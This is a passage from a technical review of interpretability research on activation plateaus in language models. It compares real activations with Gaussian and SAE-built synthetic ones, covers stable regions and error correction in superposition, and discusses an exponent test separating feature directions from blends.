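| Real activation | 24.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Structured latents | 26.7 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Gaussian vector | 29.8 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
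| Frequency-matched latents | 32.9 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

Frequency-matched latents are now further from real targets than Gaussian vectors. Giglemiani and colleagues think the curves for frequency-matched targets start out steeper, so the slope has to change more before it counts as a bend. If so, a late bend does not indicate robustness, because the model responds strongly from the first step.

This is also the only L2-based measure on which structured latents clearly beat frequency-matched ones after correcting for distance. It is the paper's best evidence that cosine similarities between latents matter for this test. But the comparison doesn't include random latents, which did as well as structured ones on the main measure, so it can't show that the structure caused the advantage.

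Measuring KL divergence instead of L2 distance gave much the same ranking as the steepest-slope results, though structured targets were only slightly ahead of frequency-matched ones on the fractional scale (0.26 against 0.32). Giglemiani and colleagues trusted this measure less because they found that KL divergence rises in a step-like curve even when they perturb the final layer just before the output, where no later layers can correct the change. Some of the step shape could therefore come from how the model turns scores into probabilities.

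### What remains of the case against the bag

A synthetic activation could differ from a real one because it was built from the wrong latents, or because no combination of SAE latents fully matches a real activation. To distinguish these explanations, Giglemiani and colleagues pushed activations towards SAE reconstructions of real targets, which use the latents the SAE chose. When the steps were of equal length, the reconstructions were indistinguishable from real targets (KS distance 0.02). They took this as evidence that the choice of latents causes most of the difference between synthetic and real activations.

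On the fractional scale, the reconstructions' KS distance was 0.11, so even a construction that chose its latents perfectly might score around 0.11. Random latents scored 0.19. Choosing latents at random would then add only about 0.08 to the distance, much less than the gap between 0.39 and 0.02 when steps have equal length.

The sensitivity test therefore provides only weak evidence that latents have structure beyond a bag. It better supports the claim that SAE-built targets are more like real activations than Gaussian vectors are. On the fractional scale, even random latents have a KS distance of 0.19, compared with 0.62 for Gaussian vectors. This advantage could come from sparsity alone. A sum of 21 random directions with the same values would test whether the SAE's directions also matter, but Giglemiani and colleagues did not run this control.

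The choice of layer also limits the result. Layer 1 is close to the model's input, where a single latent that accounts for half of the latent activation may often only identify the current token. Deeper activations mix in more context, and a bag could fail there in ways that this experiment can't detect. When the same synthetic activations were used as starting points for perturbations, they differed more clearly from real activations.

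### Latents that fire together

Researchers can also test the bag hypothesis without perturbing anything by counting how often latents fire together. If latents i and j are independent and fire on fractions pᵢ and pⱼ of tokens, they should fire together on a fraction pᵢpⱼ of tokens.

In a project from a summer 2024 research programme, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom compared this prediction with actual counts for SAEs trained on GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2b. The actual rates were more spread out than independence predicts, with many pairs firing together much less often than expected and some more often.

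Some groups of latents that fire together have an obvious meaning. In Gemma, one latent fires on "some of" and another on "all of", and both fire on phrases in between, such as "many of". Their relative strength changes with the meaning, from "many of" to "almost all of". In GPT-2 small, latents for different uses of "how" fire together when the use is ambiguous. Synthetic activations built by drawing latents independently would almost never include both latents of such a pair, and would often combine latents that don't fire together in real text.

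Clarke and colleagues nevertheless describe most latents as independent, with only a small fraction forming clusters. This result depends partly on their method, which discarded weak links until no cluster contained more than 200 latents. A latent outside every cluster may therefore still have weaker dependencies. Rare latents are also hard to judge. Two latents that each fire on one token in a thousand should fire together by chance only about twice in two million tokens, so never seeing them together is very weak evidence about whether they are independent.

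The clusters became smaller as the SAEs became wider. The dictionaries tested in GPT-2 small ranged from 768 to 49,152 latents. A bag of latents from a wide SAE might therefore be a better approximation than one from a narrow SAE, although Giglemiani and colleagues' dictionary was already near the upper end of that range.

These counts show that the latents are not independent, but they don't show that the model responds to this dependence. Synthetic activations that reproduced the co-occurrence rates could test this. Giglemiani and colleagues listed co-occurrence among the relationships they left for future work.

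### More realistic synthetic activations

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides most of a recipe for building synthetic activations. It samples which features fire, with correlations between them, and then samples their strengths. It then enforces a hierarchy that switches some features off, and adds up the feature directions and a constant. The directions are artificial because the benchmark is meant to test SAEs on data whose true features are known. Using a real SAE's decoder directions and measured co-occurrence rates instead would produce activations that could go into a language model.

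*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses diffusion models instead of SAE latents, training them on a billion residual-stream activations from Llama models. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into a realistic sample through a series of small corrections, with no assumption that the sample is a sparse sum.

They compared the samples with real activations using the Fréchet distance,

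‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where μ₁ and Σ₁ are the mean and covariance of one set and μ₂ and Σ₂ those of the other. For a Llama model with one billion parameters, the best diffusion model scored 0.53. SAE reconstructions scored 1.99, although they start from real activations, and two sets of real activations scored 0.22. For an eight-billion-parameter model the gap was smaller, with scores of 5.93, 6.91 and 2.60.

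The Fréchet distance formula contains only means and covariances, so Gaussian vectors that match both should score about as well as a second set of real activations. But these vectors were the least realistic targets in Giglemiani and colleagues' main test. A low Fréchet distance therefore can't show that a synthetic activation will behave like a real one in a perturbation experiment.

Luo and colleagues also tested how the diffusion model's outputs affect a language model's behaviour. They mixed real activations with an equal share of noise, used the diffusion model to remove it, and put the results back into the eight-billion-parameter Llama. Llama's loss rose by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for reconstructions from an existing SAE. This suggests that the diffusion model has learned details that affect the language model's predictions, but each of these activations started as a real one and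 kept part of its content. Samples generated from pure noise don't start from real activations, so using them as targets would be a harder test.

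## Does any artificial activation have the plateau of a real one?

Of the artificial activations researchers have tested, only near copies of real activations have a plateau as flat as a real one's. These tests use artificial activations as starting points, whereas the sensitivity tests used them as targets, so the reference output here comes from the unperturbed artificial activation.

### Real and Gaussian starting points

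Heimersheim and Mendel tested this in GPT-2 small, starting some runs from real activations and others from Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance. They rotated both kinds towards other Gaussian vectors. The KL divergence rose immediately in runs that started from Gaussian vectors, but in runs that started from real activations it barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, by which point the activation had moved about two-thirds of its own length.

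Each push ran from the starting point to a target, so it subtracted the starting point's content as well as adding the target's. This probably makes the real plateaus look smaller than they are, because removing a real activation's content does extra damage. Nobody has measured whether removing a Gaussian vector's content also does extra damage.

A more serious worry is that KL divergence can produce a flat start by itself, as it did when Giglemiani and colleagues perturbed the last layer. A model with a vocabulary of two tokens shows how this happens. Suppose the log-odds of the first token start at 4, which is a probability of 98%, and a perturbation moves them steadily to −4:

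| Share of the path covered | Log-odds | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.60 |
| 75% | −2 | 2.00 |
| 100% | −4 | 3.86 |

The log-odds change at a constant rate, yet the first quarter of the path produces only 2% of the final KL divergence.

This affects both real and Gaussian starting points, but perhaps not equally. If the log-odds start at zero, meaning even odds, a shift of 2 produces a KL divergence of 0.43, six times as much as the same shift from 4. A Gaussian vector that made the model's prediction less confident could therefore have a steeper KL curve even if no layer responded more strongly to the perturbation.

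Heimersheim checked for effects of this kind by perturbing the twelfth layer instead of the second. The difference between real and random vectors disappeared, so he concluded that the model's conversion of activations into outputs doesn't cause it. He doesn't say whether he varied the starting points or the targets in this check. Measurements of L2 distance are better evidence because they don't involve probabilities.

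### Starting from SAE latents

Giglemiani and colleagues measured L2 distance after the final layer and added two of their SAE-built constructions to the comparison. They perturbed 1,000 activations of each kind towards Gaussian vectors in steps of length 0.5, and recorded the step at which the distance passed 20, which comes later when the plateau is flatter.

Real activations had the flattest plateaus. Structured synthetic activations, whose latents match some of the cosine similarities found in real ones, had curves about the same as those of Gaussian vectors. Frequency-matched activations, which match only the latents' firing rates and values, had the steepest curves. Both kinds of synthetic activation were better targets than Gaussian vectors by the main measure in the sensitivity test, but neither was clearly better as a starting point.

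The paper describes the synthetic plateaus as less pronounced in its abstract but as absent in its conclusion. The measurement supports only the weaker claim, because a single threshold can't distinguish a steady ramp from a flat stretch followed by a jump.

Even real activations don't have a flat L2 curve. Giglemiani and colleagues describe the early part as a straight line whose slope varies between perturbations. Some slope is expected because a vector added to the residual stream stays in the sum. If the later layers didn't respond to a perturbation, the L2 distance would equal the perturbation's length, so the curve would be a straight line with slope 1 that passes 20 at step 40. If the curve from a given starting point passes 20 sooner, the later layers amplify the perturbation, and if it passes 20 later, they cancel part of it. Giglemiani and colleagues don't report the slopes in these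 terms, though they would show whether the model removes small perturbations from real activations or just doesn't respond to them.

### Why the synthetic activations fall short

Giglemiani and colleagues tested whether the gap arises because an SAE's dictionary can't express whatever gives a real activation its plateau. They encoded and decoded real activations, and the reconstructions had plateaus too, so a sum of SAE latents can have a plateau if the latents are the ones the SAE uses to encode a real activation. They saw this as further evidence that the choice of latents, not reconstruction error, causes most of the gap.

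The SAE reconstructions are also a limited exception to this section's answer. A plateau is a region, so every point well inside it has a flat area around it, including points that no text would produce. A good reconstruction is close to the original activation, so it is probably on the same plateau. This shows that the SAE's errors are too small to move the activation off that plateau, but it doesn't show that anyone can create a plateau somewhere new.

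The constructions have another weakness that the paper doesn't test. Each replacement latent receives the value of the latent it replaces, even if the two normally fire at very different strengths. For example, a latent that usually fires at 20 might receive a value of 8. If later layers respond to thresholds, many features in a synthetic activation could be near their thresholds, where a small perturbation is enough to switch them. Drawing each latent's value from its own usual range would remove this problem. The paper also doesn't use random latents as starting points, although they did surprisingly well as targets after the correction for distance, nor does it use samples from the diffusion models of Luo and colleagues.

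### Stable regions

The plateau around a real activation is part of a larger pattern. Janiak and colleagues took the last-token activations A and B of two prompts after the first layer and moved in a straight line from A to B, keeping the rest of the first prompt in place. At the end of the model, they measured the L2 distance from the unperturbed activation and divided it by its value at B. On this scale, a model that responds in proportion to the change gives a straight line with slope 1. A slope of 10 means the output is changing ten times as fast as on that line.

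For prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" instead of "very", the curve was flat near both ends and jumped in between. The gap between the scores of the two prompts' top predictions changed similarly, so the jump corresponds to a change in what the model predicts. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the residual stream divides into stable regions with sharp boundaries.

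These regions form during training. In randomly initialised OLMo models the curves were close to straight, and they sharpened as training went on. They were also sharper in larger models, in a comparison of models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models gave similar results, but Gemma did not. This matters for anyone who chooses Gemma for plateau tests because it has good SAEs.

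The regions are much bigger than the pieces into which a network's on–off gates divide its activation space. Janiak and colleagues counted the gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B whose sign differed between the two ends of a path. Typically hundreds or thousands differed, but the output usually jumped only once along the path.

It is less clear whether the regions correspond to meanings. Janiak and colleagues argue that they do, partly because three hand-picked pairs of similar prompts gave nearly straight curves, as expected inside a single region. But each curve is divided by its value at B, so a straight line could represent a tiny total change or a big one. In a wider search, the two prompts in each of the pairs with the gentlest curves consistently ended in the same token. One pair combined a phrase about selling furniture with one about striking up a tune, both ending in "the". After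 a single layer, the last token probably accounts for most of the activation, so the two vectors would be close together whatever the texts were about. The search is therefore better evidence that the regions correspond to tokens than to meanings, at least this early in the model.

### How layers build a plateau

To find which part of GPT-2 Large creates plateaus, Shinkle and Heimersheim moved between two activations in small steps and froze one component at a time, replacing its output in every layer with its average over all the steps. Freezing the feed-forward outputs removed the plateaus completely, while freezing the attention outputs changed the curves little. A version of the model without the usual rescaling had nearly identical plateaus, so either rescaling is unnecessary or the other components can replace it.

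They also computed each feed-forward layer's Jacobian, the table of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, and used its overall size to measure sensitivity. This sensitivity peaked at the boundary between plateaus. A moderate peak in each layer is enough to make the boundary sharp, because the effects of successive layers roughly multiply. If one layer multiplies small differences by 0.8 near a real activation and by 1.5 at the boundary, ten such layers multiply them by about 0.11 and 58. This would explain why plateaus are sharper when more layers lie between the perturbation and the measurement, and why the twelfth-layer check found nothing.

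The number of neurons that switch on or off also rises moderately near the boundary. Together with the gate counts from Qwen2, this suggests that a boundary is where many neurons change at about the same time.

The account explains how a plateau forms between two real activations, but not why the low-sensitivity areas should lie around real activations rather than Gaussian ones.

### Gaussian points in larger models

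An October 2026 test by Finlayson and colleagues complicates the contrast between real and Gaussian activations. They rotated activations through a full circle in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with seven or eight billion parameters, and measured how fast the output of a block of layers changed at each angle. The output changed slowly around real activations, and its rate of change peaked about 90° away on either side.

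But Gaussian activations also sat in such a basin, as did shuffled activations, in which each coordinate comes from a different real activation. The speed at the starting point was not enough on its own to distinguish real activations from artificial ones.

Two other measurements did distinguish real activations from artificial ones. The first was how much a block of layers lengthens an activation. Real, Gaussian and shuffled activations all lay in a region of low growth, but real ones often sat on a small peak within it. The artificial ones had no such peak, or only a very small one in Qwen, and at many layers they shrank. A simple growth threshold separated real from Gaussian activations well. At each model's best layer, the real activation grew more than the Gaussian one in 96% to 99% of random pairs.

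The other measurement, taken along a path between two activations, is closer to the plateau test. Between two real activations, the output moved slowly near each end and quickly in the middle, so a barrier separated them. Pairs of artificial activations generally shared one basin, with no barrier. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from artificial ones almost as well as the growth threshold did, and this held on 128 new pairs.

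In these models, Gaussian activations have low sensitivity but no region of their own. This seems to conflict with the GPT-2 result, where the output changed as soon as the activation moved away from a Gaussian vector. Differences in measurement could explain this. Finlayson and colleagues compared speeds at different angles on the same circle, so a basin is slow only relative to its surroundings. Their blocks also often covered just a few layers, which gives small differences fewer layers in which to grow, and many of their experiments removed the preceding text. Running the older test on these models, from an early layer to the last, would show whether the conflict is real.

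### Error correction

Heimersheim and Mendel went looking for plateaus because of a theory about superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so that the features interfere. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, study how a network could compute with such features. They treat each feature fₖ as either 0 or 1 and require a direction rₖ that reads it from the activation a with an error below ε:

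|rₖ · a − fₖ| < ε

A single layer can compute the logical AND of every pair of features in this form. But in a deeper network, each layer receives the previous layer's errors and may enlarge them. If an error of 0.04 tripled at every layer, it would exceed 1 after three layers, which is more than the difference between a feature being on and off.

Their remedy is to put an error-correction layer after each computing layer. This layer outputs the same features with the error divided by a large factor, so a deep computation stays accurate but needs twice as many layers. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the proof covers up to roughly d^1.5 features in d dimensions, or about 21,000 features in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) also treats accumulating error as the obstacle to depth, and gives a different construction that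 eliminates the error.

Error correction would produce a plateau around any activation whose features are all clearly on or off. A small push changes many features slightly, and the next layers undo the changes. A Gaussian vector probably has many features partly on, with some near a threshold, so small pushes switch those immediately.

The frequency-matched activations are hard to reconcile with this theory. They contain as many latents as a real activation and nothing else, so they should be clean, yet their curves were the steepest. The theory could still be right if SAE latents are not the model's features, or if the borrowed values left the latents only partly active. But in either case, the experiment provides little evidence for or against error correction.

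Hänni and colleagues call the plateaus in GPT-2 weak evidence for an error-correcting mechanism. Their proofs assume that features are sparse and take only two values, but they think real networks might use dense or continuous features.

### Familiar inputs

Lawrence Chan, a co-author of that theory paper, doubted in a comment on the GPT-2 report that the plateaus supported the theory. A model that behaves correctly can't be very sensitive to small variations in its input. For example, a model can answer a test question correctly after several different sets of worked examples, even though its activations differ slightly each time. Real activations should therefore have plateaus with or without superposition. There is no reason to expect the same stability for activations unlike anything in training.

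Heimersheim agreed that the experiment couldn't show whether the model uses superposition. He replied that correct behaviour was a reason to expect plateaus but didn't explain how the model achieves them. The L2 curves suggested that later layers damp a disturbance when the activation is familiar. He still thought this damping required some kind of error correction in those layers, perhaps just neurons with thresholds.

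Chan and Heimersheim are both right, because Chan explains why training would favour plateaus, while Heimersheim asks what the trained layers do. Chan's explanation fits the growth of stable regions during training and the failure of every artificial starting point, including the frequency-matched ones, to match a real activation's plateau. However, it would also have fitted many other results. Chan claims only that unfamiliar activations may be unstable, so a Gaussian vector with a wide plateau would hardly have refuted the explanation.

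### A return to the data manifold

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim discuss a third possibility, that real activations lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the whole space (a manifold) and the later layers move slightly displaced activations back to it. This would also be a form of error correction, but it wouldn't need feature directions that stay the same throughout the space.

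Finlayson and colleagues have some evidence that artificial activations move back towards more natural regions as they pass through a model. They inserted artificial activations at various layers of Llama and followed them forward. After more layers, the activations lengthened at close to the rate of real ones, which the researchers interpret as such a return.

The evidence is indirect because many different vectors have the same growth rate. Each layer also adds its own output to the residual stream, so an inserted vector makes up less and less of the total. That alone could cause some drift towards ordinary values.

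Even if an artificial activation returns to the manifold, it might not have a plateau around it, because two nearby starting points could both end up among natural activations but in different places. That would reconcile the drift in Llama with the steep curves around Gaussian vectors in GPT-2.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

One way to test whether plateaus come from error correction or familiarity is to build activations from SAE latents that never fire together in text, each at a strength that is normal for it. If later layers correct features one by one, these activations should have plateaus despite being unfamiliar. Plateaus would be strong evidence for error correction, but their absence would be hard to interpret as long as nobody knows how closely SAE latents match the model's features.

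A simpler experiment, which needs no SAE, would be to run the model on random strings of tokens and test for plateaus around the resulting activations. The model's own layers produce these activations, so their features should be about as clean as usual, but the input is unlike the training text. Much weaker plateaus would favour Chan's explanation. The perturbation would have to come several layers in, since after one layer the activation may reflect little beyond its own token.

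To test the manifold explanation, an experimenter could estimate which directions lie along the manifold from the differences between activations for many close paraphrases of one text. If the explanation is right, perturbations along the manifold should survive to the last layer, while equally long perturbations off it should shrink. If the model instead corrects each feature separately, it would remove both kinds when they are small enough. The perturbations would also need matched covariance, or the comparison would have the same problem as one using isotropic noise.

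Experiments on small networks could test whether superposition matters for plateaus. If networks with as many dimensions as features develop plateaus just as sharp as those in networks with fewer dimensions than features, the need to suppress interference doesn't produce them.

The theory also implies that perturbations along a single feature should leave the plateau sooner than perturbations spread over several. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this in 2026 by comparing candidate feature directions with mixtures of them.

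## Can matched random directions be told apart from feature directions in larger models?

Matched random directions can be told apart from feature directions on average, but the margin is small. The evidence comes from two 2026 studies that used differences between real activations as random directions. The first measured how soon a model responds to a push in each direction. The second tested whether it responds sooner to a pure direction than to a blend of two.

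### How soon each direction breaks the plateau

In the March 2026 post *Finding features in transformers*, Ferreira da Silva, mentored by Heimersheim, tested Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B. He computed contrastive directions from English to Mandarin, Python to Haskell and male to female, using two sets of thirty matched prompts for each. He then took ten further prompts from one side of a contrast and rotated their activations towards the other side, at layer 2 in Gemma and Llama and layer 7 in Qwen. He measured the response as the L2 distance at the second-to-last layer.

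For comparison, the experiment also moved activations along differences between the activations of random prompts from FineWeb, a large collection of mostly English web text. These are mixture directions, so they have the covariance of real activations.

The contrastive directions broke the plateau at much smaller angles in every combination of model and concept shown, though the post gives only curves, not a ratio. In Gemma, the result also held when measured by KL divergence or cosine distance, and at layer 8, where the plateaus were weaker. The model's behaviour changed along with the late activations. Ferreira da Silva reports that in Qwen, the share of Mandarin tokens in the output peaked at about 80% near a 20° rotation, close to where the response curve peaked.

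SAE latents didn't stand out in the same way. The experiment tested the latents most active on each prompt, latents drawn at random from the dictionary, and latents that fire on the opposite side of the contrast. In most cases the model responded to them about as it did to the random differences. This roughly matches the result in GPT-2 small, where Lee and Heimersheim found SAE latents on both sides of their mixture baseline.

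The contrastive directions had an advantage in this comparison because each push removed something the base activation contained. Pushing an English prompt towards Mandarin removes its English features, while adding the difference between two unrelated prompts removes no specific content. Pushing along an already active latent strengthens existing content, and in Lindsey's small model this did much less damage than removing it. The contrastive directions were also averages over thirty pairs, while each random direction seems to have come from only one pair.

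A contrastive direction may also point toward a region that the model's activations often occupy. Finlayson and colleagues mapped a block of Llama's layers around activations from English, Chinese and Greek Wikipedia, and found a separate basin for each language. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they found two basins along a refusal direction. Moving the activation at one response token into the refusal basin made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue.

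They also used the basins to set steering strength. When they moved each English activation to the lowest point of the neighbouring basin, Llama's top prediction on web text was Chinese 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the best fixed strength. So the early response along the English–Mandarin direction could mean that another basin is close by along that direction. That alone wouldn't make the direction a feature, because they also found barriers between unrelated real activations.

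### Comparing two directions with their blends

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim published a stricter test on 25 June 2026. It compares two directions with combinations of those two, so it doesn't matter whether a direction produces a large response. They call the combinations mixtures, but I use "blends" to avoid confusion with the mixture directions tested in GPT-2.

The base activations came from thirty FineWeb prompts of five tokens each, unrelated to the concepts under test. The main experiments perturbed layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B. For each pair of directions, they first removed the part along the base activation and made the two directions perpendicular to each other. They then rotated the base towards

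d(φ) = cos φ · d₁ + sin φ · d₂

where φ runs from 0° (only d₁) to 90° (only d₂). For each φ they recorded the breaking angle α, at which the median response over the thirty prompts passed a threshold. The threshold was half the largest response along d₁ or along d₂, whichever was smaller, so both pure directions were certain to reach it.

A rotation by α moves the activation sideways by sin α times its length. If the pure directions break the plateau at angles α₁ and α₂, the scaled components of a blend at its breaking point are

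u = sin α · cos φ / sin α₁

v = sin α · sin φ / sin α₂

The last step fits one number, the exponent p, in

|u|ᵖ + |v|ᵖ = 1

The pure directions lie at (1, 0) and (0, 1) by construction, and p determines the shape of the boundary between them. At p = 2, the boundary is part of a circle, so only the total scaled length of the push matters. As p grows, the boundary bulges outwards and approaches a square. In that limit, each direction has its own threshold, and the plateau holds until either component reaches its threshold.

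In an even blend, u and v have the same value t. Then 2tᵖ = 1, so t = 2^(−1/p), and the distance to the boundary is

√2 · t = 2^(1/2 − 1/p)

This is 1.00 at p = 2 and 1.06 at p = 2.42, the average p for contrastive directions. The largest possible value is 1.41. If both pure directions broke the plateau at 20°, an even blend with p = 2.42 would break it at about 21.3°, and the test depends on differences of this size.

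Dividing each component by the distance at which its own direction breaks the plateau removes differences in raw sensitivity. Suppose the response is quadratic, and two directions break the plateau at sideways distances of 0.2 and 0.4. An equal blend of the two breaks it at 0.25. Because this is further than 0.2, it could look like a preference for the more sensitive direction. After scaling, the blend's components are u = 0.89 and v = 0.45. Their squares sum to 1, so p is 2 and there is no preference.

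The exponent also doesn't depend on how steeply the response rises. A long plateau followed by a jump can have p = 2, as long as the jump comes at the same scaled distance in every blend.

### The exponents and their null distribution

The contrastive set had 33 directions: nine for programming languages, ten for natural languages and fourteen for concepts such as gender, wealth and tense. Making two overlapping directions perpendicular distorts them, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim kept only the 318 pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.1.

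They also tested two other kinds of candidate, MELBO directions and SAE directions. MELBO, a method by Andrew Mack and Alex Turner, searches for the direction that changes a later layer's activations most, without using labelled prompts. For the SAE directions, they took the 33 latents most active on a sample of FineWeb prompts, out of about 16,000 in one layer 2 SAE for Gemma.

| Direction | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p | Extra distance for an even blend, at the mean |
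|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 | 6.2% |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 | 3.3% |
| Random-difference | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 | 0.5% |
| Isotropic | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 | 0.5% |

The random-difference directions are the strictest control because they use the same averaging as the contrastive directions and keep the covariance of real activations, but pair the prompts at random. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built forty of them from a sample of 10,000 FineWeb prompts, which gave 710 pairs with little overlap.

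The match is imperfect. Nineteen of the 33 contrastive directions run between English and another language or code. FineWeb prompts rarely contain either, so the covariance estimated from them may describe those directions poorly. Separate exponents for the fourteen semantic concepts would show whether this matters. An average over thirty unrelated differences also spreads over many features, while differences between matched prompts presumably involve only a few. A direction concentrated on a few features might therefore also score above the control, even if it corresponds to no single concept.

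The null should be the controls' measured scores rather than the theoretical value of 2, because all three control means are slightly above 2, which suggests a small upward bias in the procedure. The MELBO interval excludes 2 but includes the random-difference mean of 2.05. If the errors are roughly normal and independent, the contrastive mean is about four standard errors above the random-difference mean, the SAE mean about two and a half, and the MELBO mean about one and a half. The evidence for a difference from random directions is therefore strong for contrastive directions, reasonable for SAE latents and weak for MELBO.

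The mean exponent for contrastive directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across six models from different families, and with other layers, thresholds, response measures and sources of text. The plot of these variations includes only contrastive directions, so readers have to assume that the controls would stay near 2 in each setting.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that a quadratic response can't produce the error correction that computation in superposition requires. If all its sensitivities are equal, it favours no direction. If they differ, a blend of two sensitive features gets a bigger response than an insensitive feature. The second problem remains at the measured exponent, p = 2.42. An even blend of two equally sensitive features needs a push only 6% longer than either feature alone to get the same response, so it still gets a bigger response than any feature that needs a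 longer push than the blend does. The measured exponent therefore shows that pure directions get bigger responses than their own blends, which is a weaker result than every feature getting a bigger response than every blend.

### Could a quadratic response produce a high exponent?

The fitted equation leaves out one possibility. Two directions can interact in a quadratic response even if they are perpendicular, for example because later layers partly cancel one with the other. The boundary is then a tilted ellipse,

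u² + v² + 2ρuv = 1

where ρ is the strength of the interaction. An even blend reaches this boundary at 1/√(1 + ρ). With ρ = −0.11 that is 1.06, the same as for p = 2.42 without an interaction.

For a single pair, the sweep can't distinguish the two explanations, because φ stops at 90° and both components are always positive. Over that range, the tilted ellipse and the curve with p = 2.42 never differ by much more than 1% of the distance from the origin. The fit for the wealth and gender pair, which gave p = 2.40, missed the measured points by 1.2% on average.

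Reversing one of the two directions would show which explanation is right, because it changes the sign of the interaction. The tilted ellipse would then put the even blend at 0.95 and lower the fitted exponent to about 1.7, whereas a real preference for the pure directions would keep the exponent above 2.

Interactions are unlikely to explain the results across the whole set of pairs. If the interactions' signs varied at random, about half the pairs would have exponents below 2 and the median would stay near 2, but the contrastive median is 2.30. Random signs could explain why the controls' means are slightly higher than their medians, since ρ = −0.11 raises p by 0.42 but ρ = +0.11 lowers it by only about 0.27.

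A consistently negative interaction would still produce the contrastive result. The signs aren't entirely arbitrary, because every language direction has English on the same side. But two pushes away from English would presumably change the late activations in similar ways and so reinforce each other, which would lower the exponent.

Language directions could also lower it because of how the barriers between languages are arranged. The barriers that Finlayson and colleagues found between their three language basins form a T, with English as the largest basin. If a straight barrier cut across the paths to both Chinese and Greek, an even blend would reach that barrier at 0.71 of the scaled distance, which means p = 1. Few such pairs affect the average, because the overlap filter mostly removed pairs of natural languages.

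### Why SAE latents looked random in March but not in June

The two results on SAE latents measure different things. The March comparison measured the size of the response, while the June scaling removed that size and left only how much more strongly the model responds to pure directions than to blends. Suppose two latents and a typical random difference all break the plateau at 40°. The latents look no different from the random difference, but with p = 2.28 their even blend breaks the plateau at about 42°. That two-degree gap would be hard to see in the March curves, and nobody had plotted blends.

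Single latents don't break the plateau sooner than random differences, though they should if the model responds more strongly to single features than to blends and random differences are blends of many features. One possible reason is that random differences have much of their length in high-variance directions, to which models tend to be more sensitive. This could offset the weaker response to blends. The latents in a dictionary also vary widely in sensitivity, and the scaling hides this.

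The choice of latents may matter too. The June latents were the most active across thousands of prompts, while the March latents were the most active on a particular prompt or came from elsewhere in the dictionary. The June result also comes from a single SAE in one model. It's evidence that some common latents lie near directions the model favours, but it doesn't extend to the rest of the dictionary. Measuring both the breaking angle and the exponent for the same latents would show whether the two results conflict.

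### Rotated directions and a toy model

To check whether the exponent depends on the contrastive directions themselves, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated both directions in each of forty pairs towards random ones. The median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. This fall is evidence against a bias that affects every pair equally, but rotation would also weaken an interaction between the two directions, so the result doesn't rule out the tilted ellipse.

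Nobody knows the true features of Gemma, so they repeated the test in a small network with known features. Dmitry Vaintrob designed the network, which removes noise from inputs in which only two features are on. It has 1,024 neurons for 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 features. Its connections are random and fixed, and only two overall scale factors are adjusted to reduce the error.

Pairs of true features gave exponents between 3 and 3.4. The exponent fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true features, and to about 2 for random directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim infer that the exponents measured in language models are probably lower bounds, because contrastive directions only approximate the model's features.

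That inference is plausible, but the toy network can't confirm it. Its designer built it to correct errors, so it shows that the test detects error correction when it is present, but doesn't rule out other causes of an exponent of 2.3. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim put little weight on the exact values because the network has two layers, features that are only on or off, and an unusual activation function.

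In the toy network, the rule for pairs doesn't extend to large blends. In one example with 8,192 features, single features broke the plateau at lengths of 4.1 to 4.3 and an even blend of two broke it at 4.70, which fits the pair's exponent of 2.91. If the same rule held for all the features at once, a random direction would have to go about 3.5 times as far as a single feature, but it broke the plateau at 5.93, only 1.4 times as far. Researchers therefore can't use the exponent in a language model to predict how much milder a random direction should be than a feature, and have to measure that gap directly.

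### A high exponent is not enough

In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried to find features by searching for directions with high exponents. The search found directions that had high exponents but didn't otherwise behave like features, so they concluded that an exponent above 2 seems to be necessary but not sufficient for a direction to be a feature. Heimersheim calls the results of such a search "pathological directions" and warns that the metric becomes unreliable when researchers optimise for it.

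The test is more trustworthy for directions found by another method, because they weren't chosen for their exponents. Even then, the evidence applies to groups rather than individual cases. In the wealth and gender example, the median response over prompts was larger along each contrastive direction than along isotropic directions at every angle, but at some angles the response was larger for as few as 63% of the prompts.

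*Francisco Ferreira da Silva's Shortform* describes a follow-up that applies the test to another kind of direction, taken from Anthropic's J-lens method. According to *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, the J-lens multiplies an activation by a Jacobian and then applies the model's final rescaling and its conversion to token scores. This gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction.

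Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested 100 pairs of these directions for Chinese tokens, at layer 36 of 64 in Qwen3.6-27B. They judged that the model didn't favour these directions over their blends, although it did favour contrastive directions. English tokens were harder to test because only one pair had a cosine similarity below 0.1.

If J-lens directions are features, then a feature doesn't need an exponent above 2. If the test is right, the J-lens finds directions that are useful for reading the model but that the model's error correction doesn't favour. Ferreira da Silva wrote that the result lowered their confidence in the J-lens and, because the J-lens otherwise seems to work well, in their own method too.

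## What must a baseline match before an error can be called pathological?

The right baseline for an SAE error depends on what "pathological" means, and the word can mean at least three things.

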